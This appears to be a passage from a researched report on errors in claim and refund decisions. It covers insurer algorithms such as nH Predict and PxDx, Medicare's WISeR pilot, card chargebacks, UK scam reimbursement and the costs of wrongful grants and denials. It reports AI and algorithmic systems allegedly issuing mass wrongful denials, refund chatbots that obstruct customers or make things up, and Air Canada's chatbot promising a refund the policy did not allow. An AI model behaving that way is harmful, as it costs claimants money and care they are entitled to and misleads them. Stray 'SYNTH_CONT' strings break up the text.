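A 2024 Senate investigation provides better evidence. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which cites the investigation. But the company adopted naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its algorithm, so the timing doesn't establish which of them caused the increase.

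Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims because federal law overrides them, but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealthcare told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, but the families say an algorithm made them. They could win on that point without proving any forecast wrong, so the case may end without establishing how accurate nH Predict is.

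On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company expected to gain from it, and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement. The order also covers projected savings, the pay and evaluations of staff who recommend care after a hospital stay, government investigations, and the company's internal AI review board. Some of the records go back to 2017. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

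The court gave the company more time to comply, first moving the deadline from 30 March to 29 April. Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, describes the material as tens of thousands of documents. The court extended the deadline again in May in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

Since then the two sides have argued over damages. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families say members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a review process they never got. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices filed with a regulator, but the families say it raised this defence too late.

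No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did what the complaint alleges. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

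At the payment stage, Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay, and sets aside the claims that don't match. A federal lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, alleges that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. The complaint cites reporting by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, with an average review time of 1.2 seconds (Recamara).

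Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctor's signature added nothing to the software's decision. A law that requires a clinician to sign every denial may therefore not ensure that a clinician reviews the file.

Cigna calls the suit baseless and says that PxDx is not AI and applies to only a small subset of claims. Cigna is probably right that PxDx isn't AI, since it matches codes against a list by a fixed rule, but a patient whose claim is wrongly refused owes the same amount either way. The speed of the reviews doesn't show that the denials were wrong, because if Cigna never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a longer review might not change the decision. A judge allowed the case to proceed in March 2025, but the allegations remain unproven.

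### How many Medicare Advantage denials are wrong

Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The table adds KFF's earlier results, as reported in Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023) and the American Hospital Association's *KFF: MA insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization determinations in 2023* (2025).

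| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 35 million | 50 million | 53 million |
| Share denied, fully or partly | 6% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Share of denials appealed | 11% | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, fully or partly | 82% | 81.7% | 80.7% |

The Medicare Advantage denial rate has fluctuated over the years and was 7.4% in 2022. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports higher rates for 2025 from a newer KFF analysis, with denials at 12% in Medicare Advantage, 14% in private Medicaid plans and 18% in marketplace plans. The newer analysis uses a different dataset, which insurers began publishing in March 2026 under a new rule, so the higher Medicare Advantage figure does not necessarily mean that denials rose.

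Patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 denials in 2024 and won about 93 of those appeals. The other 885 went unappealed, which amounts to 3.6 million denials over the year. The high success rate doesn't show that most of the unappealed denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. KFF also acknowledged that some appeals may succeed by supplying a document that the first request lacked.

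Measuring how many denials are wrong requires checking a random sample, including denials that nobody appealed. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of 250 refused requests and 250 refused payments from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, all from one week in June 2019. Doctors and coding experts reviewed the files and concluded that 13% of the refused requests and 18% of the refused payments had met Medicare's rules.

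Some insurers applied their own extra criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for unnecessary documents. Many of the wrongly refused payments came from simple mistakes, such as a reviewer overlooking a document or an insurer failing to update its software.

If the 13% error rate still held in 2024, about 530,000 of that year's denials would have been wrong. But the sample is seven years old and predates much of the software now in use. It also covered only denials, so it can't be used to estimate how often the same insurers approved care they should have refused.

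### The case for refusing some care

Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by ordering more procedures, some of which don't help the patient. According to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has cited an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste. A review before treatment can also prevent payment of a fraudulent claim, which is far easier than recovering the money later.

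Unlike a wrongly granted shop refund, which hardly ever hurts the customer, a wrongly approved health claim can hurt the patient. Unnecessary back surgery, for example, carries risks. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) argues that reviewing elective procedures that lack clear evidence of benefit can save money and spare patients side effects.

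Unnecessary care also costs other members money. In a plan with 100,000 members, 1,000 unnecessary procedures at $5,000 each cost $5 million, or $50 a member. An insurer that approved every claim would have to raise premiums, and some people would then drop their insurance.

This is a good argument for checking claims and refusing some of them. It doesn't justify refusing valid claims to keep premiums down, since those patients have paid premiums too. It also gives little guidance on how strict to be, which depends on how much of the refused care is useless.

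In June 2025 the major Medicare Advantage insurers pledged to make prior authorization easier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF: Nearly 53M prior auth requests submitted in Medicare Advantage in 2024*. Within days, CMS announced that it would extend prior authorization to more of traditional Medicare.

### WISeR pays contractors when care does not happen

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Private technology companies use AI to help review requests for these services. At least one company's software can approve a request by itself but must send any request it would refuse to a person. CMS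 requires a human clinician to review every denial.

Medicare will generally pay a claim if the company approved the request for it, and will deny the claim if the company refused, in which case the usual appeals apply. A doctor can treat the patient without making a request, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to a Government Accountability Office decision reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

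Medicare's regular contractors recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. Under CMS's payment rules, however, a WISeR company earns money for a refusal unless a resubmission or appeal overturns it. The amount depends on the average price of the service in the region, and companies can receive up to 20% of the savings. CMS also scores them on speed and accuracy, but a low score cuts their payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

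A simplified example shows how weak that protection could be. Suppose a company refuses 100 valid requests for a $2,000 procedure and earns 20%, or $400, for each refusal that stands. If doctors get 10 of the refusals overturned by resubmitting, the company still earns $36,000. A 10% penalty for poor quality would reduce this to $32,400. The company would have earned nothing by approving all 100 requests. In practice, doctors may resubmit more often than this, since they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. CMS can also withhold the company's payment altogether.

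*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. In the first three months of the experiment, called WISeR, two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. These numbers are weaker evidence of wrongful denial than they seem, because CMS chose services prone to waste. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 2024, before WISeR began, traditional Medicare refused 22.5% of requests for the few services it reviewed in advance, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate.

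The delays are harder to defend. The companies were supposed to answer requests within three days, but one took 83 days. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that no letters had gone out. Hanson notes that the companies mostly blamed a rushed start. In Washington, 16 hospitals told the state hospital association that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

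Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software would not be ready, and said it would approve every request until it was. That must have let through some wasteful procedures, but approving by default was better for patients than making them wait. Innovaccer deserves credit for the offer, since a company paid for each refusal had little reason to make it. Ohio doctors still complained of long waits in March.

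Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared electronic health records from the six pilot states with those from other states. Levin-Scherz reports that, relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the first six months and the remaining WISeR services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused the drop.

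The study doesn't show whether the patients needed the missing care, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services* also points out. The drop includes useless procedures that WISeR prevented, useful ones that it blocked or delayed, and requests that doctors didn't bother to make. The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted to see, or patients may have had procedures that were delayed earlier.

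CMS could settle much of this by having independent doctors check random samples of both approvals and refusals. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked it for basic figures on denials, delays and appeals, and complained that it had not released comprehensive data, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. CMS has at least begun to let doctors with an approval rate of 80% or more skip the reviews for a year, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*.

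### Employers who say UnitedHealth paid too much

In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it improperly approved claims and charged undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). Their health plans are self-insured, meaning the employer pays workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer to process the claims. If UnitedHealth wrongly approves a claim, the employer loses the money.

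In two lawsuits, patients accuse UnitedHealth of refusing too much in Medicare Advantage, where it keeps some of what it doesn't spend, and employers accuse it of approving too much in self-insured plans, where it spends their money. The allegations are unproven and the plans differ in many other respects, so the lawsuits can't establish that the company errs in whichever direction benefits it financially. But a deployer can test its own agent for this bias fairly easily by submitting the same claims twice and changing only who pays.

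## Refunds and card payment disputes

Unlike a Medicare Advantage insurer, which has to pay the claims it approves, a bank that accepts a customer's card payment dispute can usually pass the cost to the merchant, who then has to argue for the money back. Card disputes therefore tend to favor the customer, and since 2024 the UK has tested a similar approach to bank transfers.

### One disputed payment, from complaint to ruling

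A shopper pays $200 by credit card for headphones from an online shop, and a month later she tells her bank that she never bought them. The shop has already received the money through its own bank, called the acquirer. The shopper's bank asks her to explain what happened, without yet requiring proof, and decides whether her complaint fits one of the card network's grounds for a dispute. Visa (2024) groups its grounds under fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrived. According to RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4*, a payment company's guide, the bank has 120 days from the processing date to start an online fraud dispute.

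If the bank sides with her, it sends the transaction back to the acquirer, which takes the $200 out of the shop's account. This reversal is called a chargeback, and the shop may not learn of the complaint until the money is gone. If the shop's account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss, so it has good reason to watch for merchants with many disputes.

The shop can accept the loss or contest it. To contest it, the shop must supply proof, which in this case means evidence connecting the shopper to the purchase. The shopper's bank keeps the money in the meantime, and the shop's bank, called the acquirer, has to start the next stage, pre-arbitration, in which the two banks try to settle. If the shopper instead complains that the headphones never came, the shop's response normally returns the money to its side, and the shopper's bank has to start pre-arbitration if it still disagrees. ServiceNow's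 *About pre-arbitration and arbitration* (2026) sets out which bank starts in each kind of dispute. If the banks can't settle, either can ask Visa for a ruling, and the loser can sometimes appeal.

An arbitration ruling is rarely worth seeking over a $200 pair of headphones. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, says Visa charges $600 for a ruling. If the losing side pays that fee, the shop stands to gain $200 or lose another $600, so it needs to be more than 75% sure of winning. In small disputes, whoever holds the money after pre-arbitration will therefore usually keep it.

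Mastercard adds an informal stage at the start of a dispute. According to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026), Mastercard alerts the merchant, who can refund the customer or send evidence that the customer made the purchase. If the merchant doesn't reply, a formal chargeback follows.

### Why the system favours the customer

Under Regulation Z, the US federal rule on credit cards, a customer who reports a billing error in writing within 60 days of the statement can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates. The bank must finish within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. Billing errors include charges for goods that the merchant never delivered.

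Debit cards fall under Regulation E. The customer's money has already left the account, so the bank has 10 business days to investigate and can take longer only if it provisionally returns the money. Regulation E doesn't treat undelivered goods as an error, so a debit card customer with that complaint depends on the card network's rules. To hold a customer liable for a credit or debit card payment, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it.

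Merchants also have financial reasons to give in. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) estimates that each chargeback costs a merchant $128 on average in outside fees and internal costs, while a US bank spends $9 or $10 on each dispute. Mastercard sells tools for avoiding chargebacks, so it benefits from a high figure. But if the $128 is roughly right, a shop that is sure to face a chargeback over a $100 order loses less by refunding at once ($100) than by contesting the chargeback and winning ($128). For the $200 headphones, the shop would need a 64% chance of winning for contesting to break even with refunding.

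The networks also penalise merchants with too many disputes. Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for payments made without a physical card, such as online purchases:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

In the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, Visa classes a merchant as "excessive" at 1.5%, down from 2.2% before April 2026, if it also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Acquirers have tighter limits, measured across all their merchants: 0.5% for a first warning level and 0.7% for "excessive". An acquirer may therefore press a shop that is still well within the merchant limit. Mastercard's merchant threshold is 1.5% and 100 chargebacks a month, according to the payment company SeamlessChex.

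Romanyshyn (2026) reports in *Visa chargeback rules in 2026* that each dispute above Visa's limit incurs a charge of about $8. Romanyshyn also warns that a false fraud dispute can count twice, as the bank's fraud report and as the dispute itself. If every dispute counted twice, a shop with 100,000 online sales a month would reach the limit with 750 disputed sales, or 0.75%.

Visa counts disputes rather than dollars, so a $10 dispute raises a merchant's dispute ratio as much as a $1,000 one. It generally leaves out disputes that the merchant settles through Visa's pre-dispute services. A refund agent told to keep the ratio down could therefore do so by paying small claims without examining them.

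### Proving that the customer made the purchase

Since April 2023, Visa has given merchants a better way to answer false fraud claims. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) defines first-party misuse as cardholders reporting fraud on payments they authorised, and explains that Visa wanted banks and merchants to share its cost more evenly.

Under the new rule, Compelling Evidence 3.0, a dispute fails if the merchant's evidence meets a fixed test. According to a Visa bulletin, the merchant must show that it provided the goods or service. The same card must also have paid for two earlier purchases that the bank had not reported as fraud, each processed more than 120 days before the dispute. The disputed purchase must match both of them on device or internet address, and on at least one other detail, such as the customer's login.

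Suppose the shopper had bought from the shop twice the previous year, using the same laptop and login. The shop would probably win, because a thief with a stolen card number is unlikely to have been shopping from the victim's laptop for months. If the headphones were her first purchase, the shop couldn't use the test even if she were lying. The evidence also doesn't show who was at the keyboard, so it would look the same if her teenage son had ordered the headphones on the family laptop.

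Visa has since made the test easier to use. In the US, Visa began automatically checking whether payments meet the test in October 2025, through its system for authenticating online customers, Visa Secure, and added a fee for successful cases in April 2026 (Visa, 2026). RapidCents reports that since 24 October 2026 the earlier purchases can come from more than one merchant, as long as the same acquirer processed them. But Visa no longer counts a device ID and a device fingerprint as two matches, since they are nearly the same evidence. Under a separate Visa rule, a merchant that submits false data loses access to the remedy until it fixes the problem.

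A merchant can avoid much of this argument by authenticating the customer at checkout. If Visa Secure confirms the customer's identity, the merchant is generally protected against a later fraud dispute, and the customer's bank has to absorb the loss if it accepts her claim. Evidence from checkout is also more reliable because it predates the dispute.

### False disputes and forged damage

Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). The number of payments it processed grew faster, by more than 80%, from about 138 billion in its 2019 financial year to about 258 billion in its 2025 financial year. Disputes have become rarer as a share of payments, and about one payment in 2,500 leads to one.

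Nobody knows how many of these disputes are false, because a bank that believes a lying customer records the dispute as valid. Most of the available figures come from surveys. RapidCents reports Visa's findings that 35% of cardholders had mistaken a legitimate payment for fraud, and that 70% of those who had disputed a charge assumed that an unfamiliar charge was fraudulent. In research that Visa cites, merchants attributed 18% of fraudulent disputes to "friendly fraud", the industry's name for false disputes by genuine customers.

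If the surveys are even roughly right, many false disputes are honest mistakes. For example, a customer who buys from a shop called Blue Door may not recognise a charge from BD Holdings. Putting a recognisable name on the card statement would prevent that dispute without anyone judging the customer's honesty. Treating such a customer as a fraudster would be much the same mistake that Michigan's unemployment agency made.

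Refund abuse that never reaches a bank is even harder to measure. A customer might send back an empty box or claim that a delivered parcel never came, and the shop may only suspect the abuse. Most published estimates of such abuse, and of AI-made photographs of damage, come from companies that sell protection against refund abuse.

A photograph of a broken mug used to be decent evidence because someone making a false claim had to break a mug or be good at editing images. Now an image generator can produce such a picture in seconds, though the size of the problem is hard to measure.

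Suppose a shop requires a convincing photograph with each damage claim, 5% of claims are false, and 90% of honest claimants but only 10% of liars can supply one. About 0.6% of the claims with photographs are false. If image generators let 90% of liars supply one too, that share rises to 5%, the same as if the shop didn't require photographs. The requirement would still turn away the 10% of honest customers who can't supply one.

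Asking customers to send the item back is a stronger check than asking for a photo, since a customer can generate a fake image but not a fake item. But return postage on a cheap mug may cost more than the refund, and honest customers have to do extra work because of other people's false claims. A shop might reasonably accept some false claims on cheap goods and require returns only for expensive ones.

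### A national test of paying by default

The UK has better data on whether paying by default makes people careless or dishonest. The data cover authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The usual protection against unauthorised payments does not apply because the customer ordered the payment, and no card network can reverse it.

Some banks used to reimburse victims under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required the victim's bank to reimburse eligible claims, normally within five business days and up to £85,000. The bank that received the money pays half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was not careful enough, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

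PSR (2026) reports that by the end of March 2026 banks had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money in claims that qualified, and had closed 82% of claims within five business days. The PSR also commissioned an outside evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which found that reimbursement rose from 54% to 65% of all the money lost to these scams, including payments that the rules don't cover. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded the data differently.

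The banks paid more victims without spending more on reimbursement, because losses fell. In the policy's first year, the value of scam payments was about 21% (£73 million a year) below its 2023 level. Frontier dated each scam by when it happened and counted only those reported within six months, so that recent months wouldn't look better just because victims hadn't reported yet. The result therefore excludes many investment scams, which victims can take more than a year to report.

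The PSR sees no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious, which was a risk once customers expected the bank to pay. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but that rate is a weak measure of carelessness because banks told Frontier that the standard is hard to apply even to customers they think were careless.

The number of scam payments is better evidence, and it fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. (The PSR announced that the number fell *by* nearly 35,000, probably mistaking the new monthly level for the size of the fall.) The number rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value scams such as fake online sales. Mild carelessness among customers might produce this pattern, but Frontier also found signs that fraudsters were splitting one theft into several smaller payments.

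False claims also appear to be rare. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value, and 0.2% by number, because they found the customer had invented the scam. The true share must be higher, since the data count undetected false claims as reimbursed scams. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but could not prove it.

A bigger reason for caution about these results is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed. Most people can't have become careless because of a guarantee they had never heard of, and few would think of abusing it. The UK's experience shows that a country can pay most victims for 18 months without an obvious wave of carelessness or fraud, but it doesn't yet show what happens once everyone knows the rule.

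The policy probably caused some of the fall in scams, but it applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that proportion by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by 23% at most. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but many firms also told Frontier that the new liability had led them to strengthen their checks.

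Some fraud may have moved to international transfers, which the rules don't cover. Losses to fraud on those transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Payment firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. If the policy caused all of the international rise, and scams not yet reported fell at a similar rate to the rest, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier still thinks the net effect was probably positive, because scams would have grown without the policy.

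Paying refunds by default may not work as well for shops as reimbursing scam victims does for banks. A bank that has to pay for scams can also block suspicious transfers, whereas a shop can do little about thieves who take parcels from doorsteps. Scams are also harder to fake than broken goods, because the money has to arrive in someone's account, where a bank can look for it, while a claim for a broken mug needs only a photograph.

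### Refund agents that block the way

Most customers with a complaint try the shop before the bank, and they increasingly have to deal with an AI agent first. Small (2026), in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, cites a Qualtrics survey in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service reported no benefit, four times the failure rate for AI use in general. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) concluded that bank chatbots can handle basic questions but become less effective as problems get more complex.

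None of this measures wrongful denials, since customers may hate a chatbot that correctly refuses a refund and like one that wrongly grants it. But disputed refunds are often complex, and a customer who gives up after repeatedly failing to get an answer has lost the money without ever being refused. Small blames the companies more than the software, because a chatbot follows the priorities its owner sets, including saving money at the customer's expense. Fortune reports that the payments company Klarna reversed course on replacing all its human customer service agents after complaints that its chatbot made things up.

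Obstructing refunds on card payments can also cost a shop money. If its agent keeps a customer from getting a $60 refund and the customer disputes the charge with their bank, the shop may lose the $60, pay the costs of a chargeback and move closer to Visa's limit. Visa advises merchants to act promptly when a cardholder with a valid dispute contacts them directly. It also warns that a merchant who didn't disclose its refund policy at the time of purchase may face a dispute over a return. An agent that follows its instructions may therefore still lose the shop the money if it refuses a refund under a policy the customer never saw.

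The threat of a chargeback protects only some customers. Those who paid with a gift card or by bank transfer usually can't reverse the payment, and many cardholders don't know they can. A deployer that judges its agent by chargebacks alone would miss wrongful denials of refunds to these customers.

### Who answers for a chatbot's promise

An agent can also promise money that the company's policy doesn't allow. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and, within the 90 days, applied for a refund of the difference. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow bereavement claims after travel, but later offered a C$200 coupon.

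In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

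Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't make every mistaken promise enforceable. Moffatt won because the chatbot's answer was careless and relying on it had cost money. A customer who asked the chatbot only after travelling would have had a much weaker case, since the answer couldn't have affected the decision to buy.

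The case also shows that a denial can follow the written policy and still be wrongful. Air Canada's policy excluded Moffatt's claim, but the chatbot's answer made the claim valid. An auditor who compared the refusal only with the policy would have marked it as correct. The auditor would also have needed the chat transcript to find the error.

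## Estimating what each error costs, and who pays

When Air Canada refused Jake Moffatt's refund, it kept about C$650 and he lost the same amount, so the money nets to zero between them. The net harm comes from the time both sides spent on the dispute, and from the fact that C$650 matters more to a bereaved passenger than to an airline. Harms like these determine which way an agent should lean, and they can be much larger or smaller than the sum in dispute.

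### What goes into each cost

| | Wrongful grant | Wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|
| The money itself | The payer loses it and the claimant gains it | The claimant loses it and the payer keeps it |
| The claimant's life | Usually little harm, though unneeded treatment can injure a patient | Unpaid rent, new debts, missed treatment |
| Putting it right | Investigation and recovery | The work of appealing, for both sides |
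| Later claims | More people try invalid claims | People with valid claims give up or never apply |
| Trust | Honest contributors feel cheated | Claimants stop relying on the scheme |

Hardship is often the largest cost of a wrongful denial and the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what else the claimant has. Losing $400 is a nuisance to someone with $20,000 in the bank, but someone with no savings may be evicted over it, which costs far more than $400. An agent rarely knows a claimant's savings, so the deployer usually has to use an average hardship cost for each type of claim.

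Delay adds to the hardship even when the claimant eventually wins, because back pay doesn't undo the time spent without an income. NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process* (2011) cites an official estimate that a claim for US disability benefits took 1,153 days, or just over three years, to go through every stage of appeal.

### Why a wrongful payment is not wholly lost

Economists call a payment a transfer if it only moves money from one person to another. If a shop wrongly refunds $60, the customer gains the $60 that the shop loses. Society as a whole is worse off only through side effects, such as the staff time used and the further false claims the refund encourages.

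Suppose a benefit is worth $1,000, and raising that much in tax does another $300 of damage by discouraging work and investment. Suppose also that a dollar is worth twice as much to a claimant in need as to the average taxpayer, and that a wrongful denial causes $500 of late fees and appeal costs. These numbers are invented, but they show how the sums work:

- **Wrongful denial:** the claimant's loss counts as $2,000, plus the $500. Taxpayers save $1,300, so the net harm is $1,200.
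- **Wrongful grant:** taxpayers lose $1,300 and the recipient, who isn't in need, gains $1,000. The net harm is $300. If each wrongful grant attracts, on average, half of another one, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two wrongful grants, and the harm is $600.

On these assumptions, a wrongful denial does twice as much harm as a wrongful grant. But the second sum includes the recipient's $1,000 as a gain, which seems fair for someone who misread the form and much less fair for a gang using stolen identities. If the gang's gain is excluded, the wrongful grant does $2,600 of harm, more than twice as much as the denial. A deployer therefore needs at least two estimates of the harm from a wrongful grant, one for honest mistakes and one for theft.

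The payer's own accounts show a wrongful grant as a $1,000 loss and a wrongful denial as a $1,000 saving, less the cost of any appeal. A deployer that estimates the cost of errors from its own accounts will therefore conclude that wrongful denials are profitable.

### Arguments for leaning toward generosity

In 1985 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that welfare administrators should err on the side of kindness. They will inevitably make both wrongful grants and wrongful denials, and often they can reduce one only by making more of the other. Goodin proposed a criterion for balancing the two, and concluded from it that officials should lean toward generosity when times are hard and claims are straining the budget. He acknowledged that this goes against the ordinary political and administrative impulse to clamp down.

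The mix of claims helps explain how this could be right. In the earlier example of 900 valid claims and 100 invalid ones, a stricter threshold prevented 15 wrongful grants and caused 45 wrongful denials, or three for each grant prevented. Suppose a recession doubles the valid claims to 1,800 and leaves the invalid ones at 100. The stricter threshold would still prevent 15 wrongful grants but would cause 90 wrongful denials, or six for each grant prevented. A person denied in a recession is also less likely to find a job instead.

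This reasoning fails if invalid claims rise as fast as valid ones. That may well have happened in 2020, when US unemployment offices faced mass layoffs and organised identity theft at once. Goodin's advice fits an ordinary recession better than the launch of a new programme with weak identity checks.

In *Two errors of targeting*, the economists Cornia and Stewart (1993) distinguished E-mistakes (excess coverage), where a benefit also goes to people who aren't poor, from F-mistakes (failure in the programme's main purpose), where a programme misses some of the poor. They drew on a detailed study of food programmes in nine countries and concluded that programmes open to everyone usually do better than precisely targeted ones.

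An E-mistake can be a correct decision under the rules. If every child gets a free school lunch, a rich child's lunch is an E-mistake but not a wrongful grant. The finding is therefore mainly useful to whoever writes the rules. It also matters for an agent, because a narrowly targeted programme needs more proof of eligibility, and each demand for proof can lead the agent to turn away someone who qualifies.

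A later study by Development Pathways, a social protection consultancy, used household surveys to examine F-mistakes in 38 schemes and registries across 23 countries. Among those aimed at the poorest quarter of the population or less, even the best missed 47% of the households it was meant to reach, and 12 missed more than 70%. These figures include households that never applied, so they aren't denial rates.

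A simple count of errors can also exaggerate the harm. *Unpacking the Empirics of Targeting in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a World Bank study, considers a benefit for the poorest 20%. Paying a household at the 21st centile instead of one at the 19th is an error, but the two are almost equally poor. Paying one at the 60th centile while missing one at the 5th is much worse, though it happens less often. An agent that applies an income limit will make many of its mistakes close to that limit, where paying one household instead of another does little harm overall.

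### When strictness is the kinder policy

A fixed budget can reverse the usual ranking of the two errors. A relief fund might have $1 million, enough to give $500 each to 2,000 families, in a district where 5,000 qualify. Every wrongful grant means one fewer qualifying family gets help. A wrongful denial is unfair to the family refused, but its $500 goes to the next qualifying family in the queue, so the number helped stays the same. Nearly all of the overall loss comes from wrongful grants, so an agent running this fund should be strict.

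Humanitarian agencies often have fixed budgets, so a wrongful grant can displace someone who qualifies. The World Food Programme's *Targeting Error Measurement* guidance lists underfunding among the reasons perfect targeting is unfeasible, and tells staff to plan for realistic error thresholds. Unemployment insurance and food assistance in the US pay everyone who qualifies, so one wrongful grant doesn't directly displace anyone, although a legislature alarmed by the total amount of wrongful grants may later cut benefits for everybody.

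Organised fraud is another reason for strictness, because one successful false claim can be copied. If an agent refunds $60 on a forged receipt, the same forgery may work 5,000 times before anyone notices, at a cost of $300,000. The earlier calculation assumed that each wrongful grant led to half of another on average. If each leads to one or more, the losses keep growing until someone fixes the weakness. As with identity theft in the pandemic, agents should be strict about evidence that is easy to fake and lenient with claimants whose stories are only unusual. The UK's experience of reimbursing scam victims suggests that generosity doesn't always lead to a surge in false claims, at least while few people know about it.

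When wrongful grants push up insurance premiums, healthy members tend to leave first because they get the least for their money, which raises the average cost of those who stay. But a wrongly paid $5,000 claim costs 100,000 members five cents each, while a patient wrongly refused $5,000 has to find the whole amount. People buy insurance to avoid facing such bills alone, so an insurer that gives the two errors equal weight undervalues the protection it sells.

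A scheme that pays undeserving people may lose the public support it depends on. Saunders (2015), in *Re-moralising the Welfare State*, disputes the view that a few people claiming when they should be working is "a price worth paying" for a decent system. He observes that the political right has tended to answer with pragmatic arguments. The moral objection is that people who work and pay tax are also entitled to fair treatment, and it applies even when the sums are small. But wrongful denials also destroy support, and the Dutch cabinet had to resign over them, so a deployer can't assume that strictness is politically safe.

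### How often disability insurance gets it wrong

US disability insurance, which pays people whose health prevents them from working, is one of the few schemes where economists have estimated the rates of both errors. In *How Large are the Classification Errors*, Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust compared decisions on applications from 1992 to 1996 with what the applicants said about their health in a separate survey. They counted an applicant as disabled if the applicant reported a health condition that prevented any work. On that measure, about 60% of the applicants who were finally refused were disabled, and about 20% of those awarded benefits were not.

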